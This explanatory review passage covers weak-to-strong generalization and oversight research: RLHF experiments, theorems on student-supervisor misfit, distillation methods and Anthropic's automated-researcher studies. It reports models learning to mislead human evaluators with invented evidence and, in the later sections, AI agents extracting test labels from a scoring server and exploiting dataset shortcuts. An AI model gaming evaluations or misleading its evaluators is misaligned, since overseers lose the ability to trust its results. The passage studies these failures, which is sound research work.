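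For the question-answering task, 35 people saw a long passage, a question with two possible answers, and the model's choice with an argument for it. They had three minutes to decide which answer was right. People without a time limit had established the correct answers, so time pressure made the evaluators weak. For the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run their own tests on it.

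The researchers trained two versions of the question-answering model, one against a reward model built from judgements of similar arguments and the other against one built from general chatbot preferences. For programming, they rewarded a program if it passed the two easiest tests for its problem. This imitated the evaluators in a pilot study, who wrote two or three simple tests per program. The reward's correlation with the evaluators' judgements (0.59) was nearly as high as the correlation between evaluators (0.63).

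After training, evaluators approved more of the model's outputs in all three set-ups, although hardly more of them were correct. The evaluators' error rate rose by 7 to 16 percentage points, reaching 58.5% in one of the question-answering set-ups, which is worse than tossing a coin. They accepted wrong outputs more often than before, by around 18 to 24 percentage points. Those judging programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's work, so they had not become careless. The model's wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test an evaluator wrote. Its wrong answers came with more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence. When Wen and colleagues trained the model on the correct answers instead, it improved at the task and misled people far less often.

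Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later disputed the study in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* after reviewing its code. They reported major bugs that made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit, and they argue that these bugs may account for a significant portion of the findings. When they fixed the bugs in one experiment and reran it, they found no evidence for the original claims.

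One failed replication does not settle the matter for all three set-ups, and Chandna and colleagues say they do not question the general claim that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people. But the study's main claim was that ordinary training leads models to mislead people without anyone intending it, and a broken training set-up cannot show that. The study still provides evidence that people can miss the faults in outputs optimized against a flawed reward, but how often standard training produces such outputs is still unclear.

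### Learning to judge hard problems from easy ones

Human weakness can be modelled as a supervisor who gives wrong labels on everything, or as one who labels easy problems reliably but cannot label hard ones. Mathematicians, for example, can check a school exercise but cannot label attempts at an unsolved problem. In easy-to-hard generalization, a model learns from correct labels on easy problems and must handle hard ones without labels.

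A model trained to write solutions to easy problems often fails to generalize to hard ones. In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) reasoned that the ability to judge solutions might generalize better, because checking a solution is often easier than finding it. They used MATH, a set of competition problems in five levels of difficulty. They trained a reward model on levels 1 to 3 to judge each step of a solution, then used its scores to train a student with 7 billion parameters on all five levels. These scores were the only reward on hard problems, while on easy ones the student was also rewarded for a correct final answer.

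The researchers ran the experiment with two collections of worked solutions, and the student answered the following percentages of test problems correctly:

| Source of worked solutions | Stage | Easy (levels 1–3) | Hard (levels 4–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRM800K | Before reinforcement learning | 28.2% | 12.2% |
| PRM800K | After | 45.4% | 14.9% |
| MetaMath | Before reinforcement learning | 44.1% | 14.9% |
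| MetaMath | After | 53.8% | 16.0% |

Sun and colleagues emphasise that the best student's overall score, 34.0%, slightly exceeded the 33.0% of an earlier model trained on all five levels. But most of the improvement came on easy problems, where correct answers were available. The published percentages imply that about 262 of the 500 test problems were hard, so the students solved only seven more hard problems in one case and three more in the other. The researchers also chose which version of each student to keep by its accuracy on a validation set covering all five levels, which requires correct answers to hard problems that the imagined supervisor doesn't have.

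Another training algorithm did worse when it used the hard problems. The student's score on those problems fell from 14.9% to 10.7%, but rose to 16.0% when the same algorithm used only easy problems. This is consistent with overoptimization, although a single run can't establish the cause.

The reward model was more useful for choosing between finished solutions. In weighted voting, a model writes many solutions, and each solution's vote for its final answer is weighted by its reward score. This beat simple majority voting, by a wider margin on hard problems than on easy ones. It also beat picking the highest-scoring solution (best-of-n), and Sun and colleagues suspect this is because best-of-n suffers from overoptimization. A mistaken score can decide a best-of-n choice alone, so voting is safer in that the score has to outweigh many other solutions.

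In a programming version of the experiment, a reward model trained on introductory problems picked the best of 16 programs written by a model with 34 billion parameters. This method completely solved 10.7% of interview-level problems, compared with 6.0% when the model wrote only one program. It solved 3% of competition problems, compared with 1%, but the test included only 100 competition problems.

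Models have become much better at math since Sun and colleagues' experiment. In a 2026 test, Qwen3-4B, which is smaller than their student model, solved 96.9% of 128 MATH problems without help. To repeat the experiment today, researchers would need much harder problems with known answers.

### Passing on what a small model learned

Several methods published between July and September 2026 apply the name "weak-to-strong" to reinforcement learning. They first train a small model with reinforcement learning, which takes little compute, and then use what changed in it to improve a larger model. For oversight, it matters where correct answers enter the process, because the weak model never has to judge anything if an automatic verifier compares the final answers with an answer key.

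| Method | What the strong model gets from the small one | Where correct answers enter |
|---|---|---|
| Direct-OPD | A reward for each word | The small model's training |
| W2S-OPD | An adjustment to its word probabilities | Depends on the pair of models compared |
| OPRD | A change of emphasis in its own training | The strong model's own training |
| Allspark | Passages of reasoning to build on | The small model's training |

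The "OPD" in these names stands for on-policy distillation, in which a student writes its own text and a teacher supplies feedback on every token (a word or fragment of a word). Ordinary distillation would pull a strong student down towards a weak teacher. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026), which introduced Direct-OPD, instead passes on only the difference that reinforcement learning made to the teacher. If π₀ is the small model before that training and π₁ the same model after it, the student's reward for a token is

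log π₁(token) − log π₀(token)

A token whose probability rose from 10% to 20% gives the student a reward of log 2, about 0.69, and one whose probability fell from 20% to 5% gives it a reward of −1.39. A penalty keeps the student close to its own starting point.

This works in principle because reinforcement learning leaves a trace of its reward in the model. If training maximises a reward *r* minus *c* times the divergence from π₀, the ideal result gives each reply a probability proportional to π₀·exp(r/c). Rearranging gives

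r = c·log(π₁/π₀) + a constant for each request

so anyone with both versions of the small model can recover the reward that shaped it. *Waypoint-OPD* (2026), which builds on the method, notes that real training need not reach that ideal. It also points out that the student never consults a verifier. But the teacher does. In *Not Every Token Is Worth Distilling* (2026), another follow-up, the teacher comes from reinforcement learning on outcomes. The answer key has shaped the reward before the student sees it.

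The paper that introduced Direct-OPD also claims that the method avoids the overoptimization that comes with an explicit reward model. This is doubtful in general because the recovered reward is still an imperfect proxy. Aouad and colleagues also point to earlier work that found the same rise and fall in quality in methods with no separate reward model.

*Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes W2S-OPD, which builds an artificial teacher for the student to imitate. A model gives every possible next token a raw score, or logit, before turning the scores into probabilities. *WDL-OPD* (2026) summarises the construction as

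teacher ∝ exp[z + a·(z⁺ − z⁻)]

where *z* holds the base model's logits, z⁺ and z⁻ those of a better and a worse model, and *a* sets the strength of the adjustment. The pair can be a small model after and before reinforcement learning, in which case its training reward determines the direction. It can also be one model given a correct hint and a wrong one, and then somebody has to know which hint is correct. The remaining option, a larger base model against a smaller one, needs no answer key, but it involves no supervisor's judgement either.

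OPRD relies on the verifier most directly. In *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026), the strong student is trained by reinforcement learning with its own verifier, which determines the direction of each update. OPRD multiplies the part of the update that agrees with the small teacher's earlier change by 1 + λ and leaves the rest unchanged. The teacher can speed up learning in some directions, but the verifier still determines what counts as success. According to the paper, this is why the teacher's ability does not limit the student's.

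In *Allspark*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to take turns with a frozen copy of itself in extending a chain of reasoning. The copy gave the final answer, and the trained model received a reward when that answer was correct. The researchers then replaced the copy with a stronger model, which they left unchanged.

With a 1.7-billion-parameter teacher and a 4-billion-parameter student, the teacher's help made little difference. The student answered two more of 128 logical reasoning questions correctly (82.8%, up from 81.2%) and one fewer of 128 maths problems. The special training still mattered, because a teacher trained by ordinary reinforcement learning lowered the student's maths score from 96.9% to 89.8%.

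Gains were larger on ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles in which a model must infer a rule from a few coloured grids. Inkling, a model with 975 billion parameters, reached a best score of 81.6% with a related 276-billion-parameter model as its teacher, compared with 78.1% alone. The same teacher raised the score of Kimi K2.6 by 11.5 points, and that of Nemotron 3 Ultra by 5.2 or 17.7 points depending on how long Nemotron was set to reason. Some of these gains may not come from the teacher's reasoning, because the Allspark procedure cuts off overlong reasoning and asks for an answer, while a student working alone had to reach its answer unprompted. The researchers also used the same 96 puzzles during development.

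Liang and colleagues present Direct-OPD mainly as a way to save compute, and their results fit that purpose better than oversight. An earlier related method, weak-to-strong preference optimization, comes closer to the oversight problem. It steers a strong model with the reward recovered from a small aligned model, and alignment training usually starts from somebody's preferences. If those preferences favour confident arguments over correct ones, the recovered reward will too, and the strong student will probably be better than the small model at producing confident arguments.

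## Why does the student outdo its supervisor?

Whether a weak-to-strong result carries over to superhuman AI depends on why the student outdid its supervisor. If the student did so only because it has trouble reproducing a small model's peculiar mistakes, the gain may vanish when a model that predicts people very well learns from a person. A gain that comes from pretraining knowledge might survive if the superhuman model has the relevant knowledge in a usable form. If the gain arose because training ended before the student had copied too much, whether it carries over depends on what a student copies first. Researchers have found evidence for each of these causes, and several may contribute in the same experiment.

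### Mistakes that are hard to copy

Burns and colleagues measured how often students gave the same answers as their supervisors. In many cases, students trained with ordinary fine-tuning agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, so they must have copied some mistakes. But larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones, even though they had more capacity to fit the supervisors' labels.

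A student can learn its supervisor's mistakes if they follow a rule, such as getting every long question wrong. But if 40% of yes-or-no labels are wrong at random, and the student cannot predict which ones, it does best by giving "yes" a probability of about 0.6 on every question whose true answer is "yes", which rounds to "yes" every time.

Burns and colleagues tested this on science questions, using internal features from a GPT-4-family model. The supervisor and student were both linear classifiers, but the supervisor saw only some of the features and the student saw all of them. The student could therefore reproduce the supervisor exactly, including its mistakes, by ignoring the extra features. It improved very little on the supervisor. When the researchers replaced the supervisor's mistakes with the same number of random ones, the student became much more accurate than its labels. They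 also added random mistakes to the labels of a supervisor that used 300 features. The student was nearly as accurate as that supervisor had been before they were added, so it had learned the supervisor's own mistakes but not the random ones.

In a more extreme test on the ordinary language tasks, the researchers wrote the supervisor's verdict into every question, so the student could copy it by reading. The average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002 without the confidence loss, and from about 0.8 to 0.046 with it. A superhuman model would not find a person's verdict written in the question, but if it could predict the verdict, it could copy it in much the same way.

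### How disagreement limits the student's error

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, worked out how much a student gains from failing to fit its supervisor. Their theorem covers tasks with numerical answers, such as predicting a molecule's solubility. Let *g* be the function that gives the correct answers, *w* the supervisor's function and *s* the student's. The distance between any two functions is their average squared difference:

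d(a, b) = average over inputs x of (a(x) − b(x))²

The theorem then states that

d(s, g) ≤ d(w, g) − d(s, w)

Charikar and colleagues call the disagreement between the student and its supervisor the misfit. The student's error is at most the supervisor's error minus the misfit. If the supervisor's error is 0.25 and the misfit is 0.10, the student's error is at most 0.15.

The result rests on the following assumptions:

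- The student trains with squared loss and finds the best fit to the supervisor's labels among all the functions available to it.
- Those functions form a convex set, meaning that a weighted average of any two of them is also available. This is true if researchers freeze a pretrained model and train only a final linear layer.
- The correct function *g* is one of them.

The theorem requires nothing of the supervisor, which may be as bad as one likes.

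The proof treats each function as a point in space. Training moves the student to *s*, the point in its set closest to *w*. Because the set is convex, a small step from *s* towards *g* stays inside it, and that step cannot bring the student closer to *w*, since *s* is already the closest point. The angle at *s* between *g* and *w* must therefore be at least 90 degrees. In a triangle with such an angle, the square of the longest side is at least the sum of the squares of the other two, so d(w, g) ≥ d(s, g) + d(s, w). Rearranging gives the theorem.

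Suppose the correct answers lie on a straight line and the student can only draw straight lines. The supervisor's answers rise too steeply and also wiggle around their trend. The student learns the best straight line through them, which removes the wiggle but keeps the excess slope. If the wiggle accounts for 0.10 of the supervisor's error and the slope for 0.15, the student's error is 0.15. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) builds on this distinction between errors a student can represent and errors it filters out, and argues for choosing supervisors by the errors they pass on.

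So the student benefits from being unable to copy its supervisor exactly. A student that could fit any curve would match the supervisor's answers perfectly, their disagreement would be zero, and the theorem would guarantee no improvement. This is worrying for human oversight because, if a superhuman model can represent its raters' judgements, including their mistakes, the theorem gives no reason to expect it to outperform them.

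### What happens when the assumptions fail

Disagreement alone does not show which model is wrong. The theorem resolves this by assuming that the student can reach the correct answer. Charikar and colleagues tested what happens when this assumption fails by having an eight-layer network supervise a two-layer one. The disagreement then matched how much worse the student was than its supervisor. The same thing happened with the original roles when they pretrained both networks on far less data, because the larger network then learned the poorer representation.

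If the student can get only within a distance ε of the correct function, and sees only *n* labels, the bound gains extra terms proportional to √ε and 1/n^(1/4). Both terms shrink slowly, and halving the second takes sixteen times as many labels. On a dataset of molecular solubility, the simple formula, which subtracts the disagreement from the supervisor's error, gave a negative number for four of the eight supervisors, which is impossible for a squared error. The students' actual errors in those cases were between 1.4 and 1.7, so an overseer who relied on the formula would have been far too optimistic.

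Fine-tuning a whole language model, rather than just its last layer, also breaks the convexity assumption. This may matter less, since in synthetic tests with three kinds of non-convex set, the student's gain still closely followed its disagreement with the supervisor.

Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extended the theorem to a wider family of losses called Bregman divergences. This brings in classification, where *s* and *w* are the probabilities that the student and supervisor give to "yes". But the guarantee requires the student to minimise the average of

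s·log(s/w) + (1 − s)·log((1 − s)/(1 − w))

Ordinary fine-tuning in effect minimises the same expression with *s* and *w* swapped, which the theorem does not cover. The student must also blend the outputs of *k* classifiers to make up for the lack of convexity, which adds an error of order 1/√k.

Mulgund and Pabbaraju tried the method with 100 classifiers on four language datasets, with the smallest GPT-2 model supervising three larger ones. As expected, larger students disagreed more with the supervisor and had lower losses on the true labels. However, the disagreement was consistently larger than the improvement, the opposite of what the theorem predicts. They attribute much of this to the students being unable to fit even the correct labels fully. When they measured error against the best student they could train, the figures agreed better. The diagnosis is reasonable, but checking it this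 way requires correct labels, and the theorem in any case bounds the loss, not the number of wrong answers.

*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives upper and lower bounds for classification and reaches a more cautious conclusion. The supervisor must generalize well and have confidence that matches its accuracy, and the student must not train on the supervisor's labels for too long.

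### What pretraining contributes

The misfit theorem assumes that the student can reach the right answer from its internal representation. In practice, pretraining has to supply that representation, but it can do so without including the task's answers. Burns and colleagues had AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, label photographs for two newer vision models that had learned from images without labels. AlexNet named the main object correctly in 56.6% of them. The students reached 60.7% and 64.2%, against ceilings of 63.7% and 74.9%. This makes pretraining leakage less of a concern, at least for images.

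Weak labels can also make a concept easier to find inside the student. The researchers used correct labels to train a linear classifier on a language model's internal features, and it averaged 72% accuracy on a set of language tasks. The average rose to 78% when they fine-tuned the model on weak labels before training the classifier. Fine-tuning the whole model on correct labels gave 82%. Even after fine-tuning on weak labels, the researchers still needed correct labels to train the classifier.

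*On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* tests the role of pretraining by keeping the supervisor fixed and varying how much pretraining the student has had. The students were checkpoints saved during pretraining, 154 from Pythia-6.9B and 317 from OLMo-7B. Models with about a billion parameters from the same two families supervised them in judging which replies were more helpful or harmless. The earliest checkpoints, including roughly the first 15 for Pythia, failed to beat their supervisor. With more pretraining, the students' accuracy rose past the supervisor's and then levelled off, with some fluctuation. The paper calls this change a phase transition.

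The early failures may have little to do with weak supervision. A seven-billion-parameter model near the start of pretraining is large but not yet capable, and it could well do badly even with correct labels. This happens in the paper's mathematical model, where the student has to find one direction in a space with very many dimensions. A random starting guess is almost perpendicular to the right direction, and training fails to improve it even when every label is correct. Pretraining provides a guess close enough for training to reach the right direction.

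The pull has a limit, however. In the paper's bound on the student's final squared distance from the target, one term is

2φ²/μ²

Here φ is the upper limit on how much the supervisor's systematic bias can distort each training step, and μ measures how strongly training pulls the student toward the correct answer. This term quadruples when φ doubles, and further training does not remove it.

The paper also reports that weak-to-strong accuracy at each stage closely follows how well a linear classifier can read the concept from the model at that stage. For Pythia on harmlessness, the classifier's accuracy accounted for about 90% of the variation. Some of this agreement comes from the setup, because the students were also linear layers on top of a frozen model. Still, the classifier's accuracy predicted weak-to-strong accuracy better than the model's pretraining loss did, which suggests that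 general progress in pretraining matters less than whether the concept has become easy to read from the model.

*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026) models how a supervisor could draw out such a concept. The strong model is a small neural network that learns to predict a reward made up of several tasks, each of which depends on a single direction among the *d* dimensions of the input. Pretraining has narrowed the search for each direction to a subspace of *s* dimensions, and the strong model uses the weak model's scores to find the direction within it. Ignoring constants and logarithms, this takes about s^(3/2) examples. With 10,000 dimensions and a subspace of 100, that is about 1,000 examples, whereas a learner without the subspace would need at least about 10,000.

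This is a precise account of elicitation, but it does not explain why a student would become more accurate than its supervisor on the supervised task. The supervisor's own error limits how accurately the student is guaranteed to find the direction. The benefit is that the student keeps what it knew about the other tasks, whereas standard fine-tuning on the target task alone can damage its knowledge of similar ones. Awano and Suzuki tested their predictions only on synthetic data.

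### Limits on how much the student copies

A student may also beat its supervisor because training ends before it has copied all the supervisor's errors. Burns and colleagues' training curves suggested this, since accuracy rose and then fell. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) finds the same pattern in simple networks with abundant data, where the student overtakes its supervisor early in training, then often falls back to the supervisor's level or below.

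In theory, stopping the student's training at the right moment can improve it greatly. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) studies networks whose first layer is random and fixed. In the most favourable case, which involves one especially simple kind of target, the student's error is proportional to the square of the supervisor's, so making the supervisor's error ten times smaller makes the student's a hundred times smaller. With other targets or stopping times, the gain can be smaller or disappear.

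Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, asked whether a student could outdo its teacher without any such help. In their first setting, teacher and student are both linear models, each with *p* coefficients, and both follow the same training rule until they fit their data perfectly. The teacher learns from noisy but otherwise correct labels, and the student learns only from the teacher's predictions on *m* new inputs.

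With *p* or more inputs in general position, the student can solve for all of the teacher's coefficients and becomes an exact copy. With fewer, many sets of coefficients fit the labels, and the training rule picks the smallest, which discards part of what the teacher learned. If the discarded part contains more noise than signal, the student outperforms the teacher. With too few inputs, the student loses too much of the signal, so it typically outperforms the teacher only when the number of inputs, *m*, is in an intermediate range. Depending on the noise and on how unevenly the inputs vary in different directions, that range can also cover every value below *p* or split in two.

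In a second setting, Zeinalpour and Najafi gave the student more features than the teacher. Whichever was scarcer, features or labels, then acted as the filter. When features were scarce, more labels helped, so limiting labels would not always help an overseer. The paper cites a 2025 distillation study by Busbridge and colleagues as evidence that the pattern extends to language models. That study found that adding teacher-labelled examples eventually erased the student's advantage, even when the student was much larger than its teacher.

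The teacher's errors in the first setting come from limited, noisy data and are not systematic. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (2026) separates a teacher's error into variance, which would change if the teacher had trained on a different sample, and bias, which would remain. When variance dominates, a suitable student can always learn at a better rate than its teacher. Students can also reduce bias, but only under further conditions.

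### When the supervisor's mistakes follow a pattern

If human raters approve wrong answers that sound confident, their mistakes are systematic, and a model that has read a lot of human writing could probably learn to predict them. If students beat small supervisors because small models make mistakes that are hard to copy, a student trained on these raters' judgments should do little better than the raters on confident wrong answers, and experiments with small supervisors will have been too optimistic.

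Knowledge from pretraining offers more hope, but the student probably has two relevant concepts, "correct" and "convincing to people", and the raters' labels fit the second better. Training that only rewards fitting the labels will therefore eventually favour "convincing to people", unless something keeps the student from using that concept. For the student to rely on "correct" instead, that concept would have to be much more prominent in it, and training would have to end before the student learned to use the other one.

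Early stopping may leave a student little time to learn its supervisor's errors. Burns and colleagues tested how the type of error matters by flipping some correct labels, varying where the errors fell but not how many there were. When the errors were random, students often kept improving throughout training. When the errors fell on the longest questions, students overfitted much faster than they did to a real weak model's errors. A preference for confident answers may be just as easy to learn, so early stopping may not prevent it. Limiting the number of labels is no more reliable, because it filters out whatever the training data represent poorly, which doesn't include a preference that appears throughout the data.

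An average score can hide which kinds of error a student has corrected. Suppose the raters are wrong on 20% of questions, with 12 points coming from confident, prejudiced answers and 8 from scattered slips, and the strong model's ceiling is 95%. A student that corrects every slip but copies every prejudiced answer scores 88%, for a PGR of 8/15, or about 0.53. Another student could get the same PGR by correcting two-thirds of the prejudiced answers and copying every slip. Only the second has learned to resist the raters' prejudice, and telling the two apart requires correct answers to the questions on which the raters are consistently wrong.

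## Do methods that close the gap work in a new setting?

Researchers choose weak-to-strong methods by their scores on models and data that can be checked, but people overseeing a superhuman AI would have to use those methods on different models and data. In a 2026 Anthropic study, AI agents found methods that closed nearly the whole gap on one task, and the researchers then tested some of them on other tasks and on a much larger model.

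### Nine agents and a scoring server

In the *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* project, Wen and colleagues had nine copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 do the research. Each copy worked as an agent, proposing ideas, writing code, training models and choosing its next experiment without step-by-step direction. The agents shared findings and code, and a remote server returned the PGR of each submission.

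The weak supervisor, Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, has half a billion parameters, and the strong student, Qwen3-4B-Base, has four billion. The task was to predict which of two chat replies people prefer. On this kind of task, the student models in Burns and colleagues' experiments had recovered about a tenth of the gap.

Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods, including plain training on the weak labels and training only on the labels the supervisor was confident about. Their best PGR was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 after five more days, using 800 agent-hours at a cost of about $18,000. Part of the test data came from two datasets that the researchers had kept out of training, so the 0.97 already partly reflects performance on new data.

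The agents did better when each started from a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the data. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, agents without these suggestions soon settled on similar ideas, though they still reached almost three times the human score. The comparison is uneven because the human researchers were tuning published methods, while the agents could invent new ones and had far more hours of work.

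### How one of the methods works

The highest-scoring method that Wen and colleagues describe in detail had a PGR of 0.93. It relies on the fact that if reply A is better than reply B, listing B first should not change the verdict. The method has six steps:

1. Show the strong model each pair of replies in both orders. Train a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, to find a direction along which the two orders get opposite answers. This needs no labels. Do it for every layer of the model and keep the layer where the probe fits best.
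2. The probe sorts replies into two groups without indicating which group is better. Choose the orientation that agrees with the majority of the weak labels.
3. Give an example a high weight if the probe and the supervisor agree on it with confidence, and a very low weight if they disagree. Draw a new training set according to these weights.
4. Fine-tune the strong model on this set for one pass, using the supervisor's probabilities as labels.
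5. Make small random changes to the model's adjustable parameters and move towards those that raise a consistency score on 200 unlabelled examples.
6. Repeat the procedure with 16 random seeds, which set the chance elements of training, and average the resulting models' predictions after dropping outliers.

For the consistency score in step 5, let *p* be the probability that the model prefers A when A comes first, and *p′* the probability that it prefers B when B comes first. The score is the average over examples of

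(1 − |p − (1 − p′)|) · |2p − 1|

The first factor is highest when the model gives the same verdict in both orders, and the second is highest when the model is confident. A model that gives A a probability of 0.9 in both orders has p = 0.9 and p′ = 0.1, so it scores 1 × 0.8 = 0.8. A model that gives whichever reply comes first a probability of 0.9 has p = p′ = 0.9, so it scores 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16.

The score doesn't depend on the right answer, so a model that always prefers the longer reply, whatever order the replies appear in, can score as well as one that always prefers the better reply.

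### Supervisor or student?

The supervisor has little to do in step 2, so even a very poor one can orient a good probe. Suppose the probe is right on 90% of pairs, the supervisor is right on 60%, and their errors are unrelated. They will agree on 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 58% of pairs. With 1,000 pairs, the chance that a majority vote of the weak labels orients the probe wrongly is less than one in a million. But if the probe has learned to detect length, and the supervisor tends to favour long replies, the same vote will confirm the wrong concept.

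The weak labels also affect the weights in step 3 and the training in step 4, after which the method relies on the student's own consistency. The posterior-label method, which reached 0.78, weighs the strong model's judgement against the weak labels more explicitly. It prompts the untrained strong model to pick the better reply, using several prompts and both orders, and treats the result as a prior. It then estimates how reliable the supervisor is on each kind of example and uses Bayes' rule to combine the prior with the supervisor's label. If the prior odds are 4 to 1 for A, and a supervisor that is right 60% of the time on such examples chooses B, the odds for A become 4 × 0.4/0.6, or about 2.7 to 1. The student trains on the corrected labels, and the method then repeats the correction with the student's new predictions.

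Wen and colleagues describe three other methods, which make different use of the two models:

| Method | PGR on chat | What the weak labels do | What the student's own knowledge does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe with swap-consistency | 0.93 | Orient the probe, help weight examples, guide one pass of training | Supplies the probe and directs the last stage of training |
| Posterior labels | 0.78 | Count as evidence, discounted for unreliability | Supplies the prior |
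| Overlap density | 0.75 | Train the student | Selects the half of the examples whose labels best fit its internal representations |
| Confident-first curriculum | 0.68 | Train the student, starting with the half the supervisor is surest of | Nothing beyond ordinary fine-tuning |
| Learnability smoothing | 0.62 | Train preliminary students, whose predictions become the labels | Shows which examples are hard to learn, so that their labels count for less |

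The curriculum scores 0.68 with almost no special use of the student's beliefs, so the weak labels seem to contain a lot of usable information. The two methods that use those beliefs most directly score higher. The probe method also averages 16 models, so the 0.25 difference between it and the curriculum can't all be credited to the student. Wen and colleagues give no score for the probe method without the supervisor's labels, which would be the most informative comparison.

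### From chat to maths, code and Claude

The researchers tested two of the best methods on two new tasks, judging whether maths solutions were correct and whether programs were correct. They allowed new hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) but no changes to the methods themselves. The agents' best method had a PGR of 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code, where this was about double the best human-tuned result. The other method had a PGR of 0.75 on maths and made the student worse on code.

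Wen and colleagues attribute the failure on code to the fact that the second method relies heavily on the strong model's untrained predictions, which were much weaker on code than on maths. That description fits the posterior-label method, though they do not name the method when they report this test.

The researchers next applied the posterior-label method to Claude Sonnet 4, using a dataset of chat preferences and Anthropic's production training system. The best configuration improved the held-out score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. This method had scored 0.78 on the original task, well short of the top method's 0.97, and the researchers describe no production test of the top method. Anthropic's summary nevertheless calls the posterior-label method the agents' most effective, and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* likewise reports that the winning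 method failed in production.

Their explanation is that the base model's preferences between the replies were too weak to correct the labels. In the Bayes calculation, if the strong model is evenly split between A and B, the prior odds are 1 to 1 and the combined verdict is the same as the supervisor's. The student then trains on roughly the labels it would have had anyway.

Wen and colleagues suspect that the model had preferences they failed to draw out. They asked only for a one-token choice between A and B, and letting the model reason before it answered might have produced a clearer signal. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it. The trial also changed the model, the data and the training system all at once, so we cannot tell from its result which change mattered.

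Smaller changes can also make a method fail. Le and colleagues designed a method specifically for transfer. It penalises the student for moving its internal representations far from where pretraining left them. With this penalty, a Qwen3 student trained on HelpSteer3, one of the datasets Wen and colleagues also used, beat its supervisor by 0.33 points on that dataset and by 4.69 on another set of helpfulness comparisons. On a third set, it scored 2.61 points below its supervisor. All three tests used the same models and had the same broad aim, and differed only in the source of the comparisons.

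### How far to trust the 0.97

The agents never had direct access to the test labels, but they could submit predictions as often as they liked and see the resulting PGR. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this turned the test set into a validation set, which researchers use to choose between methods.

Choosing the best of many noisy scores inflates the result even if nobody cheats. If a method's PGR varied by chance with a standard deviation of 0.05, the best of 100 runs would average about 0.125 above the method's true level. Some agents also tried many random seeds, kept the best model and used it to train the next generation of models, so lucky results could accumulate.

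Agents also extracted test labels from the server by changing their prediction on a single test example, resubmitting, and checking whether the PGR rose. They did this for the five examples they were least sure about. Limiting submissions suppressed such tricks only when the limit was as strict as around ten submissions over hundreds of hours of research.

On the maths and code tasks, agents found ways to avoid weak supervision. The most common answer to a maths problem was usually correct, so an agent could have the student pick that one. For code, agents grouped programs by the language model that wrote them and found that some groups contained more correct programs than others. They also ran the programs against tests. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified such entries. Wen and colleagues searched for methods on the chat task because it was harder to exploit.

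None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, so it is hard to be sure they caught them all. High-scoring methods that exploited patterns in the maths and code data also passed the researchers' generalization tests. The maths test used problems from a different source, and the code test used harder problems from the same source. A test on somewhat different data does not expose a shortcut that also works on that data.

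The 0.94 on maths is better evidence than the 0.97 on chat, because the researchers fixed the method before trying it on maths. The maths result makes it unlikely that the agents succeeded only through luck and cheating. However, somebody had to choose the new hyperparameters, and if they used the PGR to choose them, the score still reflects some selection.

### Fixes that carried over to larger models

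*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reports more success with transfer, though on a different problem. Claude Opus 4.8 agents looked for training methods that reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, including sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief), deception, and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). For each behaviour, five agents worked for up to 48 hours and tried to raise scores on three to five public benchmarks at once.

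In the first version of *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, the best methods closed between 26% (for sycophancy) and 96% (for reward hacking) of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score. The later version dropped "reliably" from the title.

Chen and colleagues then applied the chosen methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, often from a different developer. The gains on a benchmark the agents had never seen persisted for all ten failures. The methods also helped in almost every case under Petri, a tool in which one AI invents scenarios and converses with the model to provoke the bad behaviour. Petri is the stricter test because the researchers had used the benchmark to decide which method to carry forward.

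Using several benchmarks appears to have been essential. When agents optimized against a single benchmark for prompt injection, where a model obeys instructions hidden in the data it is processing, their method closed 70.9% of the distance on that benchmark. On two other benchmarks for the same failure, it closed 2.0% of the distance on one and widened it by 11.9% on the other. The weak-to-strong methods may have transferred less well partly because the agents in that study searched on a single task with a single pair of models.

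The new tests also resembled the old ones more than the phrase "unseen benchmark" implies, because Chen and colleagues deliberately chose tests that involved the same mechanism. For deception, they tested only lying under pressure, not whether the fix would stop a model that had been told to lie. Scores for following instructions fell with all ten fixes, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. The fixes still passed the capability check because the test was too small to rule out chance as the cause of the drops.

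The monitor found less cheating, though it may have missed some. It flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts, most of them reruns of an unchanged method in the hope of a higher score by chance. The agents had to get their code approved before running it, and a separate user account kept the unseen data out of their reach.

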